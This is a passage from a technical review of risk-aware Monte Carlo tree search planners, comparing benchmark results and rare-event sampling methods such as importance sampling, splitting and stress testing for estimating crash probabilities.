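| RAMCP | Probability of missing the target payoff | Any | True transition probabilities |
| CVaR-MCTS | CVaR at most the limit + 0.1 (q = 0.05, 95%) | 590,000 visits per internal node | Independent samples; estimate already within the limit |
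| W-MCTS | CVaR within the limit, with a margin of 0.1 (q = 0.05, 95%) | About 74,000 visits | Independent samples; total cost between 0 and 1 |
| CATSO, PATSO | Average error of the root value, C′/√n | None given | Factor of at least 1/q per level |
| Entropic search | Error of the estimated entropic risk, order 1/√n | None given | Factor exp(2βR) at a single node |
| CMDP, limit met exactly | Reward within ε of the best | Order S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) calls | Slack ζ greater than 0 |

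## What do experiments show at the budgets planners use?

The theorems often require more rollouts than a planner can run, so experiments are needed to show how well the planners work in practice. The experiments below used between about 80 and 100,000 rollouts per search.

### Traps and traffic

Kurečka and colleagues compared Threshold UCT with CC-POMCP and RAMCP on three tasks. In the first, Avoid, an agent moves through a grid maze and earns a reward of 1 for each gold tile it reaches. Some tiles are traps that destroy the agent with a fixed probability, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. In some configurations, a move can also push the agent sideways with probability 0.2. SoftAvoid uses the same maps, but stepping on a trap always incurs a small cost equal to that trap's probability of destroying the agent in Avoid, such as 0.02, and the episode continues. The expected cost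 of stepping on a trap is therefore the same in both tasks. There are 128 small maps with about 1,000 states each and 64 large maps with about 10^17 states each.

In the Manhattan task, a vehicle drives through a model of midtown with 250 junctions and random travel times estimated from real traffic. It can accept or decline maintenance requests. Completing a request earns a reward of 1, and arriving late brings a penalty of 0.1.

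Each planner ran 300 episodes of 100 or 200 steps on every configuration (a combination of map, cost limit and other settings). The table gives the share of configurations in which the average cost was within the cost limit when planners had the longest time limit per decision. The average number of rollouts per decision is in brackets.

| Task | CC-POMCP | Threshold UCT | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
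| Avoid, small maps | 0.59 (2,298) | 0.78 (705) | 0.69 (7,006) |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 0.92 (2,117) | 0.96 (574) | 0.70 (5,812) |
| Avoid, large maps | 0.77 (2,634) | 0.76 (1,017) | 0.40 (1,378) |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 0.91 (2,587) | 0.81 (1,042) | 0.52 (1,458) |
| Manhattan | 0.94 (349) | 0.75 (387) | 0.25 (427) |

RAMCP did worst on four of the five even though it had more time. Its linear program is slow to solve, and on the small maps it took more than twice as long per decision as the other planners. It performed about as well as they did when the cost limit was zero, but did worse by comparison as the limit rose. Kurečka and colleagues explain that RAMCP can detect whether a plan has any cost but estimates the size of the cost poorly.

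CC-POMCP's apparent lead on Manhattan came from declining almost every request. A vehicle that declines every request incurs no costs, so it meets any limit. In configurations that both CC-POMCP and Threshold UCT passed, Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. RAMCP's rewards were close to Threshold UCT's, but that comparison covers only the configurations in which RAMCP controlled its costs.

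The exploration constant is unlikely to explain Threshold UCT's advantage. All three planners used the value that had worked best for CC-POMCP and RAMCP in preliminary runs, and the choice of value made little difference to Threshold UCT.

### What counts as meeting the limit

A planner that uses its whole cost budget has an expected cost equal to the limit, so its average cost over 300 episodes will exceed the limit about half the time by chance. The shares in the table therefore favour planners that leave some of the budget unused, as CC-POMCP did on Manhattan.

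Kurečka and colleagues also report a looser criterion, under which an algorithm passes a configuration if a t-test at the 5 per cent level rejects the hypothesis that its true expected cost exceeds the limit by more than 0.05. Threshold UCT and CC-POMCP pass every Manhattan configuration, while RAMCP passes 45 per cent. On the large Avoid maps, Threshold UCT and CC-POMCP both pass 94 per cent.

How much looser this criterion is depends on the task. In Avoid, each episode has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the average is noisy and the test uses up most of the tolerance. With a limit of 0.15, the looser criterion allows 49 destroyed agents in 300 episodes, compared with 45 under the strict one. With a limit of zero, it allows nine instead of none. For the robot, whose limit is 0.001, a tolerance of 0.05 would be 50 times the limit.

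### Do more rollouts help?

On the large Avoid maps, Threshold UCT's share of passes under the strict criterion rose from 0.49 with 283 rollouts per decision to 0.69 with 587 and 0.76 with 1,017. On the same maps in SoftAvoid, the share fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.81, as rollouts rose from 278 to 1,042.

SoftAvoid and Avoid have the same maps, limits and expected cost per trap, but one visit reveals a trap's cost in SoftAvoid, while 98 out of 100 visits look harmless in Avoid. Comparing them therefore gives some indication of how much worse a planner does when it has to discover a danger by chance. The gap between the tasks is 0.37 with about 280 rollouts and 0.05 with about 1,000. It would be expected to shrink in this way if the planner was missing traps and more rollouts revealed them.

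The evidence isn't conclusive, because destroying the agent also ends the episode and changes the best plan. CC-POMCP's gap between the two tasks shrank only from 0.17 to 0.14 as its rollouts rose from about 570 to 2,600, so missed traps can't fully explain that planner's gap.

More rollouts barely improved CC-POMCP's results elsewhere. On the small Avoid maps, increasing its budget from 500 to 2,298 rollouts raised its share only from 0.58 to 0.59. Kurečka and colleagues attribute its poor results to the faulty budget update and the slow convergence of λ. Extra rollouts cannot fix the update, and they evidently did not speed up λ's convergence enough to improve the results much.

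### CATSO and PATSO

Trinh and colleagues compared their two CVaR planners with UCT and two of its variants, MaxUCT and PowerUCT, in five small environments. They ran 50 searches with each planner in each environment, using 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts per search, and evaluated each search on 200 simulated trips. The score is the average return of the worst fraction q of these trips, so higher is better. MaxUCT and PowerUCT scored about the same as UCT.

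| Environment | q | UCT | CATSO | PATSO | Catastrophes per 200 trips (UCT / CATSO / PATSO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 0.25 | −10 | 2 | 2 | 120 / 0 / 0 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 0.05 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 / 3.4 / 0 |
| Shortcut past a cliff | 0.05 | −14.6 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 / 0 / 0 |
| Betting game | 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21 / 2.0 / 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 62 / 1.3 / 0 |

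The cliff environment most resembles the robot's problem. A short route crosses windy cells, each with a 2 per cent chance of blowing the agent off the cliff, and a longer route is safe. The agent fell on about 4 per cent of trips with UCT and never fell with CATSO or PATSO.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret as gains in safety. In the treasure environment, the safe choice earns 2, while the risky one earns 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10 (a "catastrophe" in the table), for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO give up this average to avoid the loss of 10, which is correct under CVaR at q = 0.25 but is not what most operators would want.

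The vehicle environment has a different problem. Its highways are supposed to have low average costs, so that a planner that considers only the mean will choose them. But a highway step costs 10 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, an average of 4.8, compared with 3.4 for an ordinary street. Such a planner should therefore already avoid highways, and UCT rarely had a highway catastrophe.

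Trinh and colleagues proved their convergence theorem for nested CVaR but calculated these scores with static CVaR. A planner could therefore converge as the theorem guarantees and still score worse than another planner. The experiments also used CATSO with an expanding grid and PATSO with a cap on stored values, and the main theorem covers neither version.

The paper's other measure, the gap between the estimated root value and the best nested CVaR, sometimes ranks the two planners in the opposite order. In the vehicle environment, CATSO's gap was 1.4 and PATSO's was 5.1, but PATSO's trips were better. The difference between nested and static CVaR probably doesn't explain this. PATSO's score is close to −28, the return of a seven-step route along small lanes where every step has a reward of exactly −4. A fixed return has the same CVaR under both definitions, and nested CVaR penalises the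 riskier streets more heavily than static CVaR does. CATSO estimated the root value more accurately but chose a worse route. In the betting game, PATSO had the smaller gap, 0.008 against 0.024, but the worse return.

CATSO's scores in the betting game also varied widely between searches, with an average of −5.6 and a standard deviation of 5.6. Trinh and colleagues tuned q for their own planners, choosing among four values from 0.05 to 0.25. Because q also defines the score, they were choosing part of the test as well as a planner setting.

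### Entropic search

Santos and colleagues could check the search against the true optimum in two of their three environments, which are small enough to solve exactly by working backwards from the horizon. They ran 5,000 rollouts per search with 500 random seeds. They also adapted the utility-based search of Hayes and colleagues to entropic risk.

One of the small environments is a grid with two routes. The safer route has one slippery cell and the riskier route has three, and each slippery cell sends the agent into a pit with probability 0.01. Every action in the pit has a cost of 5. The other has four states, and the agent can accept a medium cost or take an action that may lead to a low or very high one.

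The entropic search matched the optimum, meaning that their confidence intervals overlapped, in 18 of the 19 combinations of β and exploration constant tested in these environments. The table shows the entropic risk of each method's costs, so lower is better.

| Environment | β | Exact optimum | Entropic search | Utility-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 5 | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.242 |
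| Four states | 25 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.286 |
| Grid | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.186 |

Santos and colleagues rescaled each episode's total cost to lie between 0 and 1. The robot's costs span 100 units, so its β of 0.1 corresponds to 10 on their scale, between the two values in the table. On these problems, the search needed far fewer rollouts than the exponential constant in its theorem suggests.

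The third environment is much larger. A robot packs five random grocery items into bags and is penalized 10 for each new bag, 50 for each crushed item and 40 for each spill. Raising β from 1 to 25 reduced the number of accidents in 500 episodes from 40 to 7. The utility-based search did about as well, reducing them from 40 to 5.

### CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* first tests its planners on a grid where each hazard cell adds 1 to the total cost. A trip lasts up to 25 steps, and the limit on the CVaR of its total cost, at q = 0.1, is 5. CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS both brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, and an ordinary tree search did not.

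The main comparison uses four simulated driving tasks: a highway, an intersection, a racetrack and a roundabout. Besides ordinary tree search, the baselines include two other risk-aware tree searches and two reinforcement learning methods. Each method had 30 runs per task. On the highway, the planners scored as follows:

| Planner | Reward | CVaR of cost, q = 0.1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
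| W-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary tree search | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The other three tasks gave almost the same numbers, and W-MCTS came first and CVaR-MCTS second on all of them.

These results are difficult to compare with the safety limit, which is 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20-step horizon. If the costs in the table are totals for an episode, every method met the limit easily, including ordinary tree search and the worst baseline, which had a CVaR of 0.79. If they are averages per step, no method met it. Either way, the results don't show a planner meeting a limit that the others break.

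The rewards are also surprising, because ordinary tree search, which searches for the highest reward without any limit, earned half as much as W-MCTS. A limit can only rule out policies, so the best policy under a limit never earns more than the best policy without one. Ordinary tree search must therefore have been far from the best policy for its own objective. The cost signal may have guided the other searches away from crashes that also reduce reward, or the baseline may have been poorly tuned. In either case, the table doesn't isolate the effect of controlling the CVaR.

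### How rare are the bad events?

On the robot's shortcut, 400 rollouts produce only 0.8 crashes on average. The next table shows the same calculation for the experiments, assuming that every rollout encounters the danger once.

| Danger | Probability | Rollouts per search | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure fails | 0.6 | 10,000 or more | 6,000 or more |
| Highest cost on a highway step | 0.4 | 10,000 or more | 4,000 or more |
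| Trap, small maps | 0.2 or 0.5 | 181 to 7,006 | 36 or more |
| Windy cell by the cliff | 0.02 | 10,000 or more | 200 or more |
| Slippery cell | 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Trap, large maps | 0.02 | 283 to 2,634 | 6 to 53 |
| Robot's shortcut | 0.002 | 400 | 0.8 |

None of the tests comes close to the robot's situation in this sense. Even with 283 rollouts, the smallest budget on the large trap maps, a search that sent every rollout over the same trap would miss the danger only 0.3 per cent of the time. The hazard is even easier to detect in the grid used for CVaR-MCTS, because hazard cells always incur their cost and one visit is enough to reveal it.

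This changes on the large trap maps, where the rollouts are spread across the tree. A trap with probability 0.02 goes undetected in most searches if it gets 34 visits or fewer. With 283 rollouts, that happens when fewer than one rollout in eight reaches the trap, which is probably the case for most traps on a map of 625 tiles. With 1,017 rollouts, the threshold is one in thirty. The planner gets further chances to detect a trap before the agent reaches it, because the agent replans after every move and samples nearby traps more often, and because Threshold UCT pools its observations of a transition across the whole tree. Even so, these maps are the only test here in which many searches are likely to miss a particular danger.

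But missing one trap on these maps does little harm, since the agent can step on eight and stay just under a risk limit of 0.15. On the small maps, a single trap breaks that limit, but the traps are easy to detect. The robot's shortcut is both hard to detect and dangerous enough to break the limit in one trip. Among the trap maps, only the large ones with a limit of zero have both properties, and there the planner can play safe by rejecting anything with a recorded cost.

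### What a few hundred test episodes can establish

An evaluation, like a search, can easily miss rare events. By the rule of three, 100 test episodes without a failure give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3 per cent on the failure rate, and 300 give about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the robot meets its limit of 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 episodes without a crash.

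Suppose an evaluator runs the robot for 300 episodes and applies the strict criterion from the Threshold UCT benchmark. One crash gives an average of 0.0033, above the limit of 0.001, so the robot passes only if it never crashes. A planner that always takes the shortcut has twice the permitted risk but passes 55 per cent of the time, while one that tosses a fair coin meets the limit exactly and passes 74 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a crash rate of 0.002 from one of 0.001 with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would take about 9,000 episodes.

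Most of the benchmark's limits are much higher, between 0.15 and 0.75, and 300 episodes are adequate for these. The comparison between planners is more reliable than the verdict on any one configuration. Across 600 Manhattan configurations, chance errors largely cancel, and a share of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02 if the configurations are independent. Chance therefore does not explain the difference between 0.75 and 0.25.

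Adding up episodes can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. CATSO had no falls at the cliff in 10,000 trips, 200 after each of 50 searches. If the trips were independent, the upper bound on the fall rate would be 0.03 per cent. But all 200 trips after a search test the route that search picked. About eight of them end in a fall if the route is the dangerous one, and none do if it is the safe one. The record therefore shows only that all 50 searches picked the safe route. This is compatible with a planner that picks the dangerous route up to 6 per cent of the time. At 6 per cent, the planner would fall on about 0.2 per cent of trips, eight times the apparent bound.

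In the grocery experiment by Santos and colleagues, the utility-based search at β = 25 crushed no items in 500 episodes, and the paper gives a confidence interval from 0 to 0. This interval is too narrow because it comes from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed episodes and so can't produce a crushed item if none was observed. The rule of three puts the upper bound at about three episodes with a crushed item in 500. The entropic search crushed one item, so the data don't show which of the two is safer.

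Larger evaluations take a lot of computation because the planner searches again at every step. On the large maps, a 200-step episode with 1,017 rollouts per decision takes about 200,000 rollouts. The 300 episodes for one configuration take 61 million rollouts, and 3,000 would take 610 million. The Threshold UCT benchmark already took about 128 hours on five computers.

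## Can rare catastrophes be sampled deliberately?

A simulated crash does no damage, so a planner can simulate crashes more often than they really happen. If the designer can control the simulator's random events, the planner can raise the probability of a crash and correct for the change afterwards. Other methods copy the simulations that are getting close to a crash, use a search to select the accidents, or calculate directly with known probabilities.

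### Weighting the crashes

Importance sampling draws each outcome x from an altered distribution g instead of the true distribution p, and multiplies the result by the weight

w(x) = p(x) / g(x)

The weighted average has the same expectation as a plain average if g gives a positive probability to every outcome that contributes to that expectation.

Suppose the designer raises the shortcut's crash rate in the simulator from 0.002 to 0.2. Each crash then has a weight of 0.002/0.2 = 0.01, and each safe trip has a weight of 0.998/0.8 = 1.2475. About 80 of 400 rollouts crash, with a standard deviation of 8. The estimated crash probability is therefore 80 × 0.01/400 = 0.002, with a typical error of 0.0002, or 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 50,000 rollouts for the same accuracy.

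The better estimate also improves the robot's decisions. When a planner mixed the two routes to keep the crash probability within the limit of 0.001, errors in the estimate from 400 plain rollouts over the shortcut raised the actual probability to 0.0013. With 400 weighted rollouts, it was 0.00101.

| Typical error after 400 rollouts | Plain sampling | Weighted | Weighted and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
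| Crash probability (true value 0.002) | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |
| CVaR of the return, q = 0.01 (true value −12) | 22 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean return (true value 7.8) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.025 |

Simple weighting does not improve the estimate of the mean return, because the number of safe trips now varies by chance and each has a large weight. If only 70 rollouts crash, the estimated mean return is 8.07, which is more than the robot can earn on any trip. The normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts, which lowers this estimate to 7.83. Normalising adds a small bias that disappears as the number of rollouts grows.

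Calculating the weight of a crash this way requires already knowing the crash probability, so in practice the designer changes how often an earlier event with a known probability occurs. Suppose a forklift crosses the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips, and the robot hits it on a fifth of those. If a forklift crosses on every simulated trip, the crash rate rises to 0.2 and each crash again has a weight of 0.01. The designer has to know how often forklifts cross, but can use the simulator to estimate how often the robot hits them.

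### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling can make a planner less safe if the designer overlooks one of the dangers. Suppose the shortcut's crash probability of 0.002 is 0.0008 from forklifts plus 0.0012 from ice, and the designer considers only forklifts. The altered simulator raises the probability of a forklift crash to 0.2 and makes all other outcomes, including crashes on ice, slightly rarer. In 68 per cent of searches, none of the 400 rollouts crashes on ice. The estimate is then about 0.0008, with an apparent error of only 10 per cent, and the planner accepts the shortcut as meeting the limit of 0.001. With plain sampling, it would accept the shortcut in only 45 per cent of searches.

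The estimate is still correct on average, because the occasional crash on ice has a weight of 1.25 and pushes the estimate far above the limit. But a planner that runs one search before each decision can't rely on that average. If the simulator doesn't include ice, no choice of weights will reveal it.

Weights also multiply from step to step. Suppose the robot always takes the shortcut and makes up to 100 crossings in a shift, which ends at the first crash. The probability of a crash during the shift is 0.18, and 400 plain rollouts estimate it with a typical error of 0.02. If the simulator raises the crash rate to 0.2 per crossing, every safe crossing multiplies the rollout's weight by 1.2475. Almost all the simulated shifts end within 30 crossings, so the estimate usually misses most of the later risk. Very rarely, a shift lasts much longer and gets an enormous weight in the average. With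 400 rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is 26, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

A milder distortion works better here. With a simulated crash rate of 0.02 per crossing, the typical error falls to about 0.006, a third of the error under plain sampling. The best amount of distortion therefore depends on episode length.

### Importance sampling inside a planner

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2016) adds importance sampling to DESPOT, a tree search for partially observable problems. DESPOT samples a fixed number of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determines the outcome of any sequence of actions. It then looks for the plan with the highest average reward across these scenarios, after subtracting a penalty for the plan's size to prevent overfitting. The modified planner, IS-DESPOT,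 draws the scenarios from an altered distribution. It multiplies each reward by the weight of the events up to that step, so the weights of later events don't add noise to earlier rewards.

Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed plan, the best altered distribution multiplies the probability of each starting state by

√( mean² + variance )

of the return from that state, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In one of their test problems, a tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. Opening the door without the tiger earns 10, but opening the right door when the tiger is there costs 10,000. The square root is about 5 when the tiger is on the left and 756 when it is on the right. The altered distribution therefore puts the tiger on the right in 60 per cent of scenarios.

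With 32 scenarios, IS-DESPOT was close to optimal, while DESPOT was still clearly worse with 500. Even 500 scenarios can miss the rare event once the agent has listened for the tiger, which it can do before it opens a door. What it hears is right 85 per cent of the time, so after one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right falls from 0.01 to 0.0018, close to the crash probability on the robot's shortcut. A plain sample of 500 almost always includes the event at the first probability but misses it 41 per cent of the time at the second.

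The table gives the average discounted reward on the five tasks, with one second of planning per step.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare, large penalty | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Clearing a minefield | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Sampling rocks | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman (a version of Pac-Man) | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

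The rock task has no rare disasters, and importance sampling made little difference there. In Pocman, a hand-designed distribution in which ghosts chase the player more often scored only 317.02. The version that beat DESPOT used a distribution learned from data.

To learn these distributions, Luo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations per task with ordinary DESPOT. They grouped the visited states by a few hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest mine, and measured the mean and variance of the return in each group. Rare events must still be detected, but at an earlier stage, when more computation is available. By the 3/p rule, an event that occurs in fewer than about one in 17,000 simulations may not appear in any of the 50,000.

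They also tested IS-DESPOT on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. After studying near-collisions under DESPOT, they manually increased the probability of three events: a pedestrian suddenly changes direction, the brakes fail for several steps in a row, or a distracted pedestrian walks into the vehicle. In 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times lower, with similar travel times. Both rates were below one in a thousand, so each planner had fewer than 15 collisions, which makes the factor of four imprecise. Raising the collision penalty barely lowered the collision rate, as one would expect if the planner's samples often contained no collisions.

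IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's theoretical guarantee, but in a weaker form. The error bound grows with the largest possible weight over D steps,

W_max = ( largest ratio p/g in a single step )^D

This number is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the planner doesn't alter the probabilities. The theorem therefore gives its best bound for plain sampling, and the evidence for importance sampling comes from the experiments.

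The planner must know the probability ratio for every event that the designer makes more or less frequent, although Luo and colleagues write that it needs only a simulator and not the full probability model. A simulator is enough only for the events that the designer leaves alone. The planner estimates an average, which can be a reward or a failure probability, but IS-DESPOT itself only maximises average reward and has no limit on risk.

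### Copying the simulations that come close

Splitting does not change the probabilities, but runs more simulations from trajectories that are already heading toward failure. *Monte Carlo & Rare Events* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) presents splitting and importance sampling as two of the main techniques for rare events.

Suppose a crash takes three steps. A forklift approaches with probability 0.1, the robot then brakes late with probability 0.1, and it then skids into the forklift with probability 0.2, so the probability of a crash is again 0.002. The program runs 133 simulations up to the point where a forklift may approach, and one approaches in about 13 of them. It copies these until it has 133 again, continues each copy with new random numbers, and does the same with the simulations in which the robot brakes late. The estimated crash probability is the product of the fractions observed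 at the three steps.

This takes about 400 simulations, most of which cover only part of a trip. The typical error is 41 per cent, compared with 112 per cent for 400 plain rollouts. The advantage grows for rarer events. If a crash has a probability of one in a million and happens through six successive steps, each with probability 0.1, about 32,000 partial simulations reduce the error to 10 per cent, while plain sampling would need 100 million full ones.

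Splitting estimates the probability of failure without requiring knowledge of the model's probabilities. It only needs a simulator that can save a state and restart from it, which a generative model can do. But the designer needs a measure of how close a simulation is to failure, and the failure has to develop in stages. If the robot crashes without warning, there are no simulations approaching failure to copy.

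The measure can also track the wrong danger. If it tracks only the distance to forklifts, the copies concentrate around forklifts and few reach the ice. Helal and Elvira (2025) warn in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that traditional methods often start from a small set of typical failures and can overlook others. They combine subset simulation, a form of splitting, with importance sampling from several distributions at once.

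### Searching for an accident

Adaptive stress testing fixes the robot's policy and uses tree search to choose the environment's random events instead of the robot's actions. These events include gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator returns after each step how likely the chosen events were and whether a failure has occurred. The search earns a high score for a failure and loses points for unlikely events, so it looks for the most probable way to make the robot fail. The adversary in the CVaR game also altered chance events, but it had a fixed limit on how far it could change their probabilities.

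Adaptive stress testing found mid-air collisions where plain simulation had found none. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures than plain simulation or the cross-entropy method, which also steers samples towards failures, and the failures it found were more severe and more likely.

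The search returns an example of a failure, not the probability that the system fails. With the two hazards on the robot's shortcut, it would return the crash on ice, which has a probability of 0.0012, and leave out the forklifts. In longer simulations, a single sequence of events that ends in a crash may have a probability of only one in a billion, but a million such sequences together add up to the robot's entire limit of 0.001. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

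Failures found by stress testing can still help estimate the probability of failure. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use them to build an altered environment for importance sampling. The ideal environment would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Because the search may have missed some failures, Lipkis and Agogino also try to preserve the variety of the original environment.

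Two recent papers apply related methods to language models, without planning in a search tree. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adjusts a second language model to produce a rare event more often, but limits the adjustment to keep the weighted estimate stable. In the settings that were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) chooses its altered distribution to find a rare event as early as possible, not to estimate the event's probability.

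The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, combines methods from several fields into one framework for testing safety-critical systems. Three of its four authors also worked on the survey by Corso and colleagues.

### Listing outcomes and bounding the rest

If the planner knows the transition probabilities, it can list every possible next state when it first tries an action, and calculate

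Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′ | s,a) · [ r + V(s′) ]

A single visit to the shortcut then reveals the crash and its exact probability of 0.002. In the earlier example, where the crash lay behind one of 625 possible sequences of four choices, plain sampling needed about 940,000 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Listing needs about 1,900 for the same chance, because the search only has to reach the dangerous action once.

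Listing every possible outcome is impossible when the noise is continuous and slow when an action has very many outcomes. Massas and Indelman (2026) tested this in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, using grids where a move from any cell could lead to any other. As the grid grew from 100 cells to a million, a planner that included every cell in its calculations slowed from 2.1 milliseconds per decision to 11.6 seconds. Their own planner, which lists only the outcomes it has sampled, stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds.

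A planner that skips outcomes can still account for their probability. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, assume the worst and the best about everything the search hasn't seen. For a single step, with u as the total probability of the unseen outcomes, the true value of an action lies between

(contribution of the seen outcomes) + u · V_min and (contribution of the seen outcomes) + u · V_max

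where V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. In a deeper tree, the planner adds such a term at every point where a future can leave the explored part.

After one safe rollout over the shortcut, the seen outcome contributes 0.998 × 8 = 7.984 and u is 0.002. Returns lie between −92 and 8, so the mean return must be between 7.8 and 8. The long route has only one outcome and is worth exactly 5. Two rollouts are therefore enough to prove that the shortcut has the higher mean return, even though neither crashed. The crash probability is at most 0.002, the same bound that RAMCP reaches after one safe rollout. This doesn't yet show that the shortcut is safe enough for a planner with a limit of 0.001. The bounds are certain, whichever outcomes the search happened to sample.

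These bounds can also be too wide to be useful. If each of four steps has ten equally likely outcomes, a plan has 10,000 possible futures, and 400 rollouts cover at most 4 per cent of them. The upper bound on the crash probability is then at least 0.96.

Barenboim and Indelman first used the bounds only to choose the final action. With POMCP, a standard tree search for partially observable problems, this raised the average reward over five steps from 2.18 to 3.01 on a version of the tiger problem. It made no clear difference on a much larger pursuit task. They then used the bounds to guide the search as well. Over 15 steps, the reward rose from 5.69 to 8.50 on a rock-sampling task but fell from 68.45 to 61.21 on a navigation task. They explain that a search guided by worst and best cases is cautious and may not help when planning time is short. However, this search proved which action was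 best much sooner than UCT, whose exploration bonus shrank too quickly.

Massas and Indelman extend the bounds to models that may be wrong. They assume that the modelled probabilities can be corrected by moving at most a fixed amount of probability, ρ, from some outcomes to others. With ρ = 0.001, the bound on the shortcut's crash probability rises from 0.002 to 0.003. Unlike the margin in W-MCTS, ρ doesn't shrink as the planner runs more rollouts.

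On small grids with holes in the ice, 100 to 200 simulations were often enough to prove which first action was best in about half of the decisions or more. With 500 to 1,000, the planner could prove this in nearly all decisions across much of the tested range. The proof covers the average reward under the worst allowed model and does not set a limit on failures. In these experiments, any outcome with zero probability in the model also had zero probability in every allowed alternative, so ρ would not protect a robot whose simulator has no ice.

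## Can learned failure predictors and precomputed safety rules replace rollouts?

A planner that runs 400 rollouts before each decision discards most of the results once the robot moves. If the robot comes to the same shortcut a hundred times, the planner estimates the same hazard a hundred times, each time from a small sample. Several research groups therefore do this work before deployment. Some train a safety critic, a model that predicts future cost or failure from a state and an action. Others compute a shield, a rule that forbids actions after which safety can no longer be assured.

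### Training a critic before deployment

Parthasarathy and colleagues designed C-MCTS for settings with two simulators. The planner uses a fast but inaccurate simulator for rollouts during deployment. The accurate simulator is too slow to use then, so they use it only for training.

In each training round k, a tree search maximises reward minus λ_k times cost, and the program measures the average cost V_C of the resulting policy in the accurate simulator. It then raises λ if V_C is above the limit Δ and lowers it if V_C is below, as CC-POMCP does after each rollout. The rounds end when V_C lies between Δ − ε and Δ, where ε is a small tolerance. Because λ varies between rounds, the critic learns from both risky trips (low λ) and overly cautious ones (high λ). Its training data therefore include many states in which the next action decides whether the cost will exceed the limit.

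The critic learns by a method called SARSA(0). After each simulated step, the program moves the prediction Q_c(s,a) towards

c + γ · Q_c(s′,a′)

where c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. A rollout's total cost varies with every chance event up to the horizon, but Q_c(s′,a′) already averages over many earlier trips, so this target varies less. The advantage disappears for a crash in the very next step. On the robot's shortcut, the target is still 0 on 499 trips out of 500 and 1 on the other.

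C-MCTS trains several neural networks and uses the mean of their predictions. At deployment there is no λ. When the search expands a node at depth t, it deletes an action a if

C_path + γ^t · Q_c(s_t,a) > Δ

where C_path is the discounted cost of the path from the root. An accurate critic would predict a cost of 0.002 for the shortcut, so with a limit of 0.001 the robot would always take the long route and earn 5, while a fair coin would earn 6.5. Taken literally, the pseudocode also starts C_path at zero for every new decision and never lowers Δ for costs already incurred, which would give the robot a fresh limit at each step.

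If the networks' predictions for an action differ too much, the search ignores them and keeps the action, so any sufficiently unfamiliar action is allowed. In one test, a strict cut-off for this difference (a standard deviation of 0.1) made the search ignore most predictions, and the average cost exceeded the limit. With a cut-off of 0.5, the average cost stayed below the limit.

### What the comparison with rollouts measured

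Parthasarathy and colleagues compared C-MCTS with a version of CC-POMCP, which estimates costs from rollouts. In their test problem, a rover collects rocks of unknown quality. Each sensor measurement has a cost of 1, and the discounted total cost may not exceed 1.

| Map | Reward, CC-POMCP with about 1,000,000 rollouts | Reward, C-MCTS with 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
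| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.00 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

C-MCTS earned more reward with a thousandth of the rollouts and exceeded the limit in fewer of the 100 test episodes. However, the rollout counts exclude training and the time the networks need at each expansion. Ordinary tree search given the right λ in advance earned about as much reward as C-MCTS, although it exceeded the limit more often. Much of the gain in reward may therefore come from not having to tune λ online. The benchmark is also a weak test of how the methods handle rare failures, because every measurement has the same deterministic cost, which a single rollout reveals.

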